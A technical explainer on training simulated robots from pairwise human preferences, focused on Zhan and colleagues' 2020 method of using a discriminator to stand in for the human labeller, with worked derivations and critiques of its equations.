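# Training robots on preference labels from a discriminator instead of a person

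## Learning robot behaviour from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A robot, real or simulated, receives a number, the reward, after each action. A training algorithm then adjusts the robot's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions, now usually a neural network) to increase the total reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person watches pairs of short clips of the robot and picks the better clip in each pair. A second neural network learns a reward from these choices, so nobody has to write one by hand. *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning* (Zhan, Tao and Cao, 2020) proposed reducing the time the person spends choosing by training a small classifier on a few of their choices and using it to make the rest.

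### Why rewards are hard to write

Housework, unlike a video game, has no score to use as a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward for these tasks would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what that formula should be. A rough formula is easy enough to find, but training then produces whatever behaviour scores best on it, which may not be the behaviour anyone wanted.

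Part of the difficulty, as *RDA* (2026) notes, is that a single number has to represent several aims that often compete. For a walking robot these might be speed, balance and gentle use of the motors, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each. Designers mostly do this by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports a survey of groups that had published self-driving systems. All eight that described how they designed their rewards had written a weighted sum and then changed its weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. A reward made this way fits the situations its designers had in mind, but Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues warned in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that it can mislead a robot in a new one, such as an unforeseen type of terrain.

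Large language models now also write reward code and revise it based on the trained policy's performance, and their rewards typically beat human-written ones on benchmark scores. But those scores are often based on rewards that people wrote. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested the "walk" and "crawl" rewards of a standard set of simulated humanoid tasks and found that two simple scripted policies could score well on them. One hopped while facing backwards, and the other rocked in place, which is neither walking nor crawling. Of 67 policies produced by ordinary training, nine scored above 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward. Only two people rated them, both members of the research team, and they judged all nine unnatural.

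Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, write that in many real problems defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem. People can often recognise the right behaviour when they see it, though. They could also demonstrate it for the robot to copy, but few people can show how a body with many joints and a non-human shape should move. Watching two clips and choosing one is much easier, but it conveys much less because the choice comes without a reason. Metz and colleagues regard pairwise comparison as a very limited form of feedback.

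### The loop

Earlier researchers had already trained machines on comparisons, mostly in small problems with hand-made features. Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks, on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Their system keeps two networks, the policy and a reward model, which gives each state and action a number. Three processes run side by side:

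1. The policy acts in the simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts segments out of the resulting behaviour, a segment being a short run of states and actions that a person sees as a clip of one or two seconds. The person views two at a time and picks one, calls them equally good, or says that they cannot compare them.
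3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the choices so far.

The new reward model changes the policy, the policy produces new segments, and the person compares them. The repetition matters because a reward model trained only on early behaviour scores later behaviour inaccurately.

Each recorded choice is a preference label. A tie counts as half a vote for each segment, and the system discards pairs that the person could not compare. To choose which pairs to show, the system trains three reward models on different resamplings of the labels, draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and shows the person those on which the models disagree most. The team called this rule crude, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

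The team asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. Comparisons also produced better results in the robot tasks. When the team instead fitted reward models to the simulator's exact reward totals for robot segments, the results were much worse, probably because the size of the rewards varies so widely. The team also had to tune the length of the clips. Raters took a while to work out what was happening in very short clips, while longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame.

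### From choices to numbers

A choice is not a number, so the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of segment A, and R(B) likewise. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

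Equal totals give a chance of one half, and the chance approaches one as the gap grows. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way.

To fit the model, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

loss = −[m(A) · ln P(A over B) + m(B) · ln P(B over A)].

Here m(A) and m(B) encode the person's label. They are 1 and 0 if the person chose A, 0 and 1 if the person chose B, and one half each for a tie.

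For example, if the reward model gives the three steps of segment A the values 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and the three steps of segment B the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the totals are 2.0 and 1.0. The gap between them is 1, so the model predicts that the person will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if they choose B. Training then changes the gap in proportion to the label (1 for A, 0 for B) minus the predicted probability. This difference is 0.27 if the person chose A, which widens the gap, and −0.73 if they chose B, which narrows it, so a label that contradicts the model's prediction changes the gap more.

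The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every step in both segments changes no prediction, because the segments are equally long. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, so the 2017 system rescaled its rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread.

The formula also assumes that a rater's chance of error approaches zero as the difference between two segments grows, but real raters sometimes get obvious cases wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random one time in ten. The predicted chance of either answer then never drops below 5 per cent, so one careless answer cannot produce an enormous loss. This accounts for random errors but not for systematic biases. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, uses the same formula,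 with the caveat that it is unknown how, and how much, real teachers depart from rationality, and that this can distort what the model infers.

### Labels, hours and the scripted teacher

The 2017 experiments used 700 human labels for a simulated robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, so an experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. One team member used 900 queries to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which have no obvious reward formula, in under an hour. The team estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. On those figures, replacing the person would save little unless a task needed far more labels or the raters were paid more.

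The team could judge the result because their benchmark tasks came with a true reward, which they hid from the learning system. The true reward also let them replace the person with a program, which they called a synthetic oracle and later sections call a scripted teacher. The program looks up the true reward of both segments and prefers the higher. With 700 labels the robots nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 scripted labels they slightly outperformed it, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads up to success.

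Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. There they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer a robot that stood upright. The human results are less reliable than they look, because each comes from a single run, while the scripted teacher's results are averaged over five, and because a member of the team did the labelling for two of the eight robot tasks.

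Many experiments in this field use a scripted teacher because it is free and answers at once. But it needs a reward function, and researchers ask people for comparisons when they do not have one. A scripted teacher also makes no errors unless someone programs them in, and it can respond to things a viewer cannot see. For example, the standard robot tasks penalise large motor torques. An appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* explains that the team removed this penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

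### Generative adversarial networks

The classifier in the 2020 proposal comes from another line of work. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a way of training a network to produce realistic data, such as images, by having it compete with a second network. The generator, G, turns random noise z into a sample G(z). The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that a sample is real.

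The discriminator's loss, averaged over real samples x and generated samples G(z), is

−ln D(x) − ln(1 − D(G(z))).

This is the cross-entropy loss again, with "real or generated" in place of "A or B". The generator is trained in opposition to the discriminator, minimising ln(1 − D(G(z))), which falls as the discriminator scores its output higher. Training alternates between one or a few discriminator steps and one generator step.

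Early in training, the generator's samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the generator's loss hardly changes whatever it does. If D(G(z)) is 0.01, for example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the discriminator's raw output (the value before the network maps it to the range from 0 to 1) has a size of only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest that, in practice, the generator should minimise −ln D(G(z)). This has the same end point but raises the size of the gradient in this example to 0.99.

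For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data(x) and p_g(x) say how common x is in the real data and in the generator's output. Something three times as common in the data gets 0.75. Once the generator reproduces the data perfectly, the discriminator outputs one half for everything. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real ones have to stay in step with each other, and a generator that trains too long against an unchanged discriminator can collapse into producing a few samples over and over.

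### A discriminator as the robot's reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the idea to control. The policy replaces the generator, and recordings of an expert replace the real data. The discriminator receives one state and the action taken in it, and learns to tell the robot's pairs from the expert's. It outputs high values for the robot and low values for the expert. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) instead labels the expert 1 and the learner 0, which changes only the signs.

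Training then adjusts the policy to lower the cost ln D, where D is the discriminator's probability that an action came from the robot. An action with D = 0.9 has a cost of about −0.1, and one with D = 0.1 has a cost of about −2.3, so training moves the robot towards actions that look like the expert's. The discriminator trains on the new behaviour, the policy is updated again, and the two steps repeat. In theory, the robot ends up visiting each combination of state and action as often as the expert does.

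On the harder simulated robots, Ho and Ermon's method almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On a humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data they tried, while simply copying the expert's actions never exceeded 60 per cent. The experts were policies trained on the true reward, not people. The method needed few demonstrations, but about as much simulated practice as it had taken to train the experts.

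The discriminator here measures how closely an action resembles the expert's, relative to the robot's behaviour at that stage of training, rather than how good the action is. Once the robot imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator outputs one half for good and bad actions alike.

### Where a learned judge can sit

Adversarial imitation uses the discriminator's output directly as the policy's reward, without a separate reward model.

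A reward model can also label its own training data. It adds up its predicted rewards for each of two segments that no person has compared, records the one with the higher total as the winner, and trains on that label, called a pseudo-label. Zhan and colleagues list choice by the learned reward among the possible sources of preferences, but object that it needs a good reward model to begin with. The numerical example supports their objection. If the model gives A a 0.73 probability of being preferred and the label records a plain win for A, training widens the gap between the predicted rewards and raises that probability. If the label is 0.73 instead, label minus prediction is zero and the model doesn't change. Neither label adds information about what the person wants, so any gain must come from extending correct judgements to more segments.

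The main method covered here keeps the judge separate from the reward model. A stand-in for the person learns from a limited number of human choices and then labels more pairs, and an ordinary reward model trains on those labels as it would on a person's. In the 2020 proposal, the stand-in is a discriminator that classifies segments as preferred or non-preferred. Its labels have the same form as human ones, so the rest of the training loop can stay the same and both kinds of label can go in one dataset. The drawback is that the stand-in adds a stage between the person and the robot's policy, and an error at any stage can affect the robot's behaviour. Zhan and colleagues thought the extra stage was worthwhile because a network that only has to pick the better segment should need far fewer human examples than one that has to assign a number to every state and action.

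## How the discriminator learns from a person and then replaces them

Zhan and colleagues train four small neural networks. The actor is the robot's policy. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from a given state, and training uses this estimate to measure whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. The discriminator, which they call the adversarial neural network, labels segments, and the reward model learns from those labels. The critic has one hidden layer of 64 units, and the other three networks have two. Although the discriminator has the same hidden layers as the reward model, the team calls it simple because its output only has to separate two classes.

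The person's part comes first. They read a description of the task, see some labelled examples and compare pairs of five-second segments, and the discriminator trains on their answers. After that, each round of training has five steps:

1. The current policy acts in the simulator from several starting states, which supplies new segments to pair up.
2. In a few rounds, the discriminator trains further on a fresh batch of labels.
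3. The discriminator labels the new pairs.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy, using the preferred and non-preferred segments and the predicted rewards.
5. The reward model trains on the labels.

The training algorithm is asynchronous advantage actor-critic, which learns from several copies of the simulator running in parallel, six in this case.

The pseudocode for the first step runs the policy several times for every action available in each starting state. This is possible in a game with a handful of buttons, but the simulated robots in the experiments choose motor torques from a continuous range, so a working program would have to try a sample of actions instead.

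### Three sources of labels

Zhan and colleagues number the possible sources of a preference label. C1 is the person, C2 is the discriminator, and C3 is the learned reward, which picks the segment with the higher predicted total. Once training is under way, labels normally come from C2.

C1 and C3 resemble two criteria that Christiano and colleagues used to evaluate a trained robot. If a true reward existed, they measured how much of it the robot earned. If not, they asked a person how well the robot did the task. Zhan and colleagues adapted these criteria to label pairs, and C3 uses a reward that the system has learned.

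However, their account of C3 changes in the experiments. They describe a synthetic oracle whose choices exactly reflect the reward accumulated in the task, which is a scripted teacher, but they also write that its labels come from their trained reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both descriptions can be right only if the learned reward ranks segments exactly as the true reward does.

### Training the discriminator

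Each human answer sorts two segments into two sets, one for preferred segments and one for non-preferred segments. The discriminator takes a segment σ and outputs a number D(σ) between 0 and 1. Training maximises

average of ln D(σ) over the preferred segments + average of ln(1 − D(σ)) over the non-preferred segments.

This is the discriminator's objective from Goodfellow and colleagues, with preferred segments in place of real data and non-preferred segments in place of generated data. It is also the usual objective for a binary classifier.

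Suppose a person prefers one of two segments from the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the untrained discriminator outputs 0.5 for both. The objective for this pair is ln 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −1.39. If training raises the output for the preferred segment to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.2, the objective rises to ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or about −0.33. Its maximum is 0, when the discriminator outputs 1 for the preferred segment and 0 for the other.

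Sorting the answers this way loses the record of which segments were compared with each other, so a mediocre segment that beat a bad one goes into the same set as an excellent segment that beat a good one. If the mediocre segment later loses to a better one, it goes into both sets, and the discriminator can at best output something like the share of comparisons that such segments win. A tie goes into neither set, so the discriminator cannot learn from it, although the reward model can.

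### From two scores to one choice

Zhan and colleagues interpret the discriminator's output as the probability that the person prefers a segment. But a preference compares two segments, and the discriminator scores one at a time. Their paper is unclear about how the two scores become one label.

For example, suppose the hopper moves forward in steady hops in segment A. In segment B, it lunges forward, covers more ground and is tipping over when the clip ends. No person has compared the two. The discriminator outputs 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B.

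If the discriminator outputs 0.8 for segment A and 0.6 for segment B, the simplest rule is to record A as the winner because its output is higher. A second rule keeps some of the uncertainty by comparing the odds. These are 4 to 1 for A and 1.5 to 1 for B, so A gets a label of 4 / (4 + 1.5), or about 0.73. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the odds as each segment's total. A third rule divides A's output by the sum of the two outputs, which gives about 0.57. If the discriminator gives only a yes or no for each segment, with a cutoff of one half, both segments count as preferred and the result is a tie.

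The rule affects how much the reward model learns from the pair. Suppose the reward model has so far rewarded distance and predicts a total reward of 2.0 for A and 2.4 for B. It then gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(0.4)), or about 0.40, of being preferred. As in ordinary preference learning, the label minus this probability sets the strength of the correction.

| Rule | Label for A | Correction in A's favour |
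|---|---|---|
| The higher output wins | 1 | 0.60 |
| Compare the odds | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Divide by the sum | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Yes or no for each segment | 0.5 (tie) | 0.10 |

The first rule makes the correction six times as strong as the last does with the same discriminator and the same two segments. It also treats outputs of 0.8 and 0.6 the same as 0.99 and 0.01, so a narrow decision counts as much as a clear one.

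A discriminator could avoid the problem by taking both segments as input. *DAPPER* (2025), a later method for teaching robots from preferences, uses such a discriminator for a different task. The discriminator receives behaviour from two policies and estimates the probability that a person could tell which they prefer. The system uses this estimate to train new policies that differ enough from the old ones to be worth comparing.

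### The reward model and its two meanings of Q

The label for A and B goes into a database as a triple of the two segments and the preference between them. Both this format and the reward model's loss, which depends on the two segments' totals, come from Christiano and colleagues.

Zhan and colleagues write Q for the total reward of a segment and describe the reward model as a network that estimates Q values. This is confusing because, in reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) normally means the reward a robot can expect from now on if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A segment's total covers only the reward within that segment.

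The total for segment B includes the ground the hopper gained by lunging, but not the fall that followed. The Q value of the lunge includes the fall and the reward lost afterwards. It also depends on the policy, since a hopper that could recover its balance would have a higher Q value for the same lunge.

Algorithms that learn Q values look ahead by using the next state. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), a widely used algorithm for robot control, repeats the update

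Q(s, a) ← reward for this step + γ · average of Q(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The version in that paper includes a bonus for randomness in the reward. In the pseudocode of Zhan and colleagues, the line for this network replaces Q(s, a) with the Q value of the best action in the same state. It contains no reward and no next state, so information about a later fall could not reach the lunge. The same line then calls for minimising the preference loss, which is a different operation.

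If the network did learn true Q values, adding them up as if they were rewards would count the same reward several times. For example, three steps with a reward of 1 each and no discount have a total reward of 3, but their Q values are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6.

This network is probably an ordinary reward model, and Q probably stands for the sum of its rewards over a segment, because the system already has a separate critic to estimate future reward. But anyone reproducing the method would have to decide how to interpret this.

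### Shaping the policy with preferences

The policy's training objective starts from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a robot for keeping its choices varied. The entropy H of a policy in a given state measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. Two equally likely actions have an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69, and a single certain action has an entropy of 0. The reward for one step becomes

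r_ME = r(s, a) + α · H,

where r(s, a) comes from the reward model and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus keeps the robot trying alternatives early on. It need not make the robot act randomly for ever, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because a clearly better action can outweigh it.

Zhan and colleagues then add the preferences. Their objective, which training maximises over the policy π, is a sum over the steps l of a segment:

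average of γ^l · r_ME over preferred segments − average of ln[exp(γ^l · r_ME) / π(a|s)] over non-preferred segments.

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps into a segment counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward at the start. The team intends preferred segments, such as A in the example, to draw the policy towards good behaviour, and non-preferred segments, such as B, to push it away from bad behaviour.

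The objective's form closely follows earlier work on learning from demonstrations. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) trained a robot to place a dish gently in a rack by learning a cost function, which is a reward with its sign reversed, from human demonstrations. They assumed that the person produces a movement τ with probability exp(−c(τ)) / Z, so lower-cost movements are more likely. Here c(τ) is the movement's total cost, and Z is the sum of exp(−c) over all possible movements.

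Z is impossible to compute exactly for most robots, so Finn and colleagues estimated it from sample movements. Each sample gets a weight w = exp(−c) / q, where q is the probability with which the robot's controller produces that movement. Dividing by q corrects for the controller producing some movements more often than others. Training then minimises

average cost of the demonstrations + ln(average of w over the samples).

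This lowers the cost of what the person did and raises the cost of the samples, especially those with large weights. The objective of Zhan and colleagues is almost the same, but with the signs reversed, preferred segments in place of demonstrations, non-preferred segments in place of samples, and the policy's probability in place of q.

Zhan and colleagues changed Finn and colleagues' logarithm of an average to an average of a logarithm. The logarithm and the exponential then cancel, because ln[exp(x) / π] is x − ln π. For a non-preferred step with x = 0.5 and an action probability of 0.2, this term is about 2.11. If the policy makes the action twice as likely, the term falls to about 1.42. The objective subtracts this term, so it improves when the policy becomes more likely to repeat an action from a non-preferred segment. Leaving aside the entropy bonus, that is the reverse of what the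 team intended.

Zhan and colleagues' gradient formula does not have this fault, but it is not the gradient of their objective. It gives each non-preferred step its share of the total weight, as in the earlier work. Such shares arise when the logarithm is outside the average. For example, two samples with weights 2 and 8 get shares of 0.2 and 0.8, whereas they would count equally if the logarithm were inside.

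A second difficulty is that Zhan and colleagues use this objective to train the policy, whereas guided cost learning uses it to train the cost function and trains the controller with a separate procedure. The reward model's output for each step of a recorded segment is fixed, so the entropy bonus is the only part of r_ME that depends on the policy. Taken literally, their gradient makes the policy more random in states from preferred segments and less random in states from non-preferred ones, but has no term that makes a preferred action more likely.

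The standard policy gradient, which Ho and Ermon give in their work on imitation, contains such a term. It averages the gradient of ln π(a|s) multiplied by Q(s, a), so each action becomes more or less likely according to its expected consequences. Actor-critic algorithms normally work this way. The program behind the 2020 experiments may have done the same. If so, the robots learned from an update that the printed formulas do not describe.

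Dividing by π(a|s) also assumes that the segments are a random draw from the current policy, since Zhan and colleagues explain π as the distribution from which that policy draws its segments. The non-preferred segments don't meet this assumption, because they are the ones that lost a comparison. Any that remain from earlier rounds also came from an earlier policy, with different probabilities. Finn and colleagues had this second problem too, and handled it by averaging the probabilities under all the controllers that had contributed samples.

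### Further training, and a possible circle

The policy changes as it learns, so the discriminator soon has to judge behaviour unlike anything the person labelled at the start. The second step of the round is meant to correct this. At set intervals, the system collects new labels for recent segments and trains the discriminator further on them, with the same objective as before. In the hopper experiment, Zhan and colleagues did this once in one version of the method, at episode 77, and twice in another, at episodes 90 and 182.

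According to the pseudocode, the new labels can come from the person (C1) or the learned reward (C3). The person's labels add information, but those from the learned reward mostly repeat what the discriminator already provided, because the reward model has been learning from the discriminator.

Suppose no one is watching the robot and the discriminator mistakenly prefers the lunging segment B to the steady segment A. The reward model trains on that label and gives lunges a higher reward. In further training, C3 compares two new segments by their predicted reward and prefers the one with more lunging. The discriminator trains on this choice, becomes more confident in preferring lunges, and labels the next pairs accordingly.

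The training is not entirely circular, since the person's original answers still influence both networks. A reward model can correct a few of the discriminator's mistakes if they disagree with most of its other labels, but it can't correct a mistake that the discriminator makes consistently. Zhan and colleagues report that the new labels for the hopper were human preferences, so the discriminator did get outside information in that case. Anyone using the method without a person at this stage would lose that safeguard.

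### In what sense the method is adversarial

In Zhan and colleagues' method, the robot's policy produces both the preferred and the non-preferred segments, and the person's choice decides which is which. They specify no separate generator, the part of a generative adversarial network (GAN) that produces the fakes.

The 2020 method also connects the policy and the discriminator differently. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a paper on adversarial imitation, describes the two usual arrangements. In a standard GAN, the generator's gradient passes back through the discriminator and indicates how to change the generator's output. In adversarial imitation, the policy receives a reward for confusing the discriminator. In the 2020 method, the discriminator's output determines labels. The policy learns from the labelled segments and from a reward model trained on those labels, and it receives no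 reward for confusing the discriminator.

The two networks also do not approach the end point of a GAN, where the fakes match the real data and the discriminator can only guess. Even when every segment is good, a person can still prefer one of each pair, so the discriminator still has something to learn, although the smaller differences make its task harder.

Some methods of learning a reward are exactly equivalent to a GAN, and Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, worked out when this is so. The policy has to act as the generator, and the discriminator has to contain the cost function in the form

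D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), with p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z,

where q(τ) is the probability that the policy produces the movement τ. Training this discriminator to tell the expert's movements from the policy's also trains the cost function. The policy, for its part, learns to lower the cost while keeping its entropy high. The discriminator of Zhan and colleagues contains no cost or reward, and the reward model learns separately, so the equivalence does not apply to it.

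These conditions do describe guided cost learning, the source of the 2020 policy objective. The policy objective is therefore the part of the 2020 method most closely related mathematically to a GAN, although it is the network that is called "adversarial". The objective resembles a GAN only in form, because Zhan and colleagues use it to train a policy instead of a cost.

The network they call adversarial is best understood as a classifier that produces pseudo-labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes the method as semi-supervised training, which combines a small amount of labelled data with a larger amount of unlabelled data. The survey also mentions a stand-in, published the same year as the discriminator, that does not use a GAN. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) used linear regression and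 a related method, support vector regression, to predict preferences from the answers collected at the start. Their model predicts one value between 0 and 1 for each pair, so it can express slight preferences as well as strong ones and leaves no separate scores to combine. They planned for it to replace 30 to 50 per cent of the human answers. Both stand-ins supply preference labels in the training loop, and neither needs two networks trained against each other.

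### Why use two models

A reward model can already predict preferences, so a separate discriminator needs some justification. Zhan and colleagues hope that a network with a binary output will need fewer human answers, and they give two other reasons for adding the discriminator.

The human answers serve two purposes. They train the discriminator, which can then label any number of new pairs, and they help train the reward model, which is used to train the policy. This gets more use out of each answer, but, as with a reward model that labels its own data, any gain depends on the discriminator judging new segments correctly. If it judges them badly, the reward model is trained on many wrong labels and few right ones, with no way to distinguish them.

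The other reason is that the labelling does not depend on the reward estimate, which is still poor early in training. The discriminator can start labelling as soon as it has learned from the first human answers. It also stays the same between rounds of further training, so the labels the reward model learns from do not change when its own predictions do.

The two networks are only partly independent. They have separate weights and objectives, so they can rank A and B differently, and the discriminator's label can then correct the reward model. But they learn from the same person, and usually from the same early segments. If that person never noticed the hopper dragging its foot, neither network would have learned to penalize it.

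## What theory says the discriminator's labels can carry

The derivation below, which is not in Zhan and colleagues' paper, uses their equations to work out what their discriminator would output if it trained perfectly. It assumes unlimited human answers and a network that can fit them exactly, so the limits it shows come from the training objective rather than from a small network or a short training run.

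### The average win rate

Suppose the system draws both segments of every pair independently from one reference set, such as the robot's early behaviour, and the person always picks one. Let p(σ) be how common segment σ is in the set, and let W(σ), its average win rate, be the chance that the person picks σ over a random segment from the same set.

A segment enters the preferred set when the system draws it and it wins. It can be either member of the pair, so it makes up a share 2 · p(σ) · W(σ) of the preferred set. By the same reasoning, it makes up a share 2 · p(σ) · (1 − W(σ)) of the non-preferred set. The objective is that of a GAN discriminator, so Goodfellow and colleagues' formula gives the best possible output, which is the segment's share of the preferred set divided by the sum of its shares of both sets:

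D(σ) = 2pW / (2pW + 2p(1 − W)) = W(σ).

The frequency p cancels, and the ideal discriminator outputs the average win rate. An output of 0.8 means that the segment would win four out of five comparisons with random members of the reference set. This output is not the probability that the segment beats any particular opponent.

The result depends on the system drawing pairs independently. If it doesn't, the output is each segment's win rate against the particular segments it was compared with. For example, a mediocre hop paired only with falls would get an output close to 1.

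### From two win rates to one target

Besides the four ways of turning two outputs into one label compared earlier, the equations of Zhan and colleagues imply a fifth. They take the two outputs, Y1 and Y2, as the probabilities that segments 1 and 2 win, although, as they point out, the two need not add up to 1. Their reward-model loss for these labels, equation 5 in their paper, therefore adds two cross-entropies, one for each output. If P is the reward model's predicted chance that segment 1 wins, collecting the terms gives

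loss = −(1 + Y1 − Y2) · ln P − (1 − Y1 + Y2) · ln(1 − P).

The two weights add up to 2, so the loss is smallest when

P = (1 + Y1 − Y2) / 2.

Training moves the reward model towards this target. For the hopper segments with outputs of 0.8 and 0.6, the target is 0.60. Elsewhere in the paper, the stored label is simply a choice of one segment, so the program may not have used this rule.

Suppose three behaviours are equally common and have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a person compares them according to the Bradley–Terry model. The best behaviour beats the middle one with probability 0.73, the worst with probability 0.88, and a copy of itself with probability 0.50, so its average win rate is about 0.70. The average win rates of the middle and worst behaviours are 0.50 and 0.30.

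| Comparison | Chance that the person picks the better one | Target from equation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best against middle | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Middle against worst | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Best against worst | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The behaviours keep their order, but the differences between their rewards shrink. A reward model that fitted the target for the best and middle behaviours would put their rewards about 0.41 apart instead of 1. That alone does little harm, because a system can rescale its rewards, as Christiano and colleagues' system did.

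The targets get weaker as the reference set gets more varied. Suppose the set contains 100 equally common behaviours, all of different quality, and the person never makes a mistake. Two behaviours next to each other in the ranking then have win rates 0.01 apart, and the target for the better one is 0.505, even though the person would choose it every time.

### Stale labels

As the robot learns, its behaviour moves away from the reference set. Suppose the policy produces behaviours with total rewards of 6 and 5, but the discriminator's outputs are still win rates against the old behaviours. The new behaviours beat the old ones almost every time, with average win rates of 0.991 and 0.976, so the target for the better one is (1 + 0.991 − 0.976) / 2, or about 0.51. The person would still choose it with probability 0.73, because the difference in reward is still 1.

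A label of 0.51 carries almost no information about which behaviour is better, and training on it can make the reward model worse. If the model already correctly predicted 0.73, training on this label would shrink the gap between the two rewards from 1 to about 0.03. The learned reward would become nearly flat among the robot's best behaviours, where the policy needs a difference in reward to improve.

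Much of the loss comes from subtracting one output from the other. The ideal outputs correspond to odds of about 110 to 1 and 41 to 1, and comparing those odds gives 0.73, which is right. But comparing odds only works if the network is accurate to a fraction of a percentage point near the top of its range. If it outputs 0.98 for both behaviours, the label is a tie. The comparison also works less well if the person answers at random one time in ten, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, because no win rate can then exceed 0.95 and the result is only 0.56. Recording the higher output as the winner would keep the label at full strength, but the network would have to put two nearly equal outputs in the right order.

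*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a theoretical paper on language models, links the number of labels a learner needs to the margin and connectivity of its comparisons, a result it credits to Pukdee and colleagues. The larger the margin between two outcomes, the larger the estimation error needed to reverse their order. In the example, the margin between the discriminator's outputs falls from 0.20 for the old pair to 0.015 for the new one, so a very small error can reverse the label.

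Retraining restores the margin if the person now compares behaviours with rewards of 6, 5 and 4, all equally common, because the target for 6 over 5 returns to 0.60. But the new comparisons are not connected to the old ones, since nobody has compared a new behaviour with an old one. Within their own batches, the new behaviour with reward 5 wins half its comparisons, and the old one with reward 2 won 70 per cent. A discriminator that fitted both batches would rank the old behaviour above the much better new one. To prevent this, some of the new questions have to pair new segments with old ones.

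A real network may extrapolate differently, because the human answers constrain its output only for segments like those the person compared. It might have learned that faster hopping is better and so separate the new behaviours by more than this calculation implies. It might also give a good but unfamiliar gait a low output because the gait resembles a stumble.

### When people do not follow the formula

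Voting theorists call the average win rate the Borda count. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that an ordinary reward model also ranks by it. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons of uniformly random pairs, with no restriction on the form of the reward, gives A a higher reward than B exactly when A has the higher average win rate. This holds even if the people who answered don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Leaving out the discriminator would therefore not change the ranking in this ideal case, but it would improve the spacing of the rewards. If the person follows the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model fitted directly to their answers would predict that the best behaviour beats the middle one with probability 0.73, not 0.60.

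If the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, a segment with a higher total reward always has a higher win rate, whatever else is in the set. This can fail for other patterns of preference. Suppose a rater picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 55 per cent, and B over C 90 per cent. If all three are equally common, A's average win rate is 0.55 and B's is 0.60, so the discriminator's label favours B even though the rater usually picks A over B. Without C in the set, the label would favour A. The label for two segments can thus depend on what else the robot was doing when the rater gave their answers.

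Siththaranjan and colleagues study one source of such patterns, which they call hidden context: anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the model, such as which rater answered or which of two aims the rater had in mind. They show that a segment's average win rate equals its percentile rank among the alternatives in each context, averaged over the contexts. A percentile depends little on how much better or worse a segment is than the alternatives. If two raters slightly prefer a fast gait and a third strongly objects because it would wear out the robot's knee, the win rate barely reflects the strength of the objection.

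In a test with artificial data, each option had a number from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number, while the rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability. An option at 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, but its average win rate is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for a safe option at 0.7. The fitted reward closely followed the win rate.

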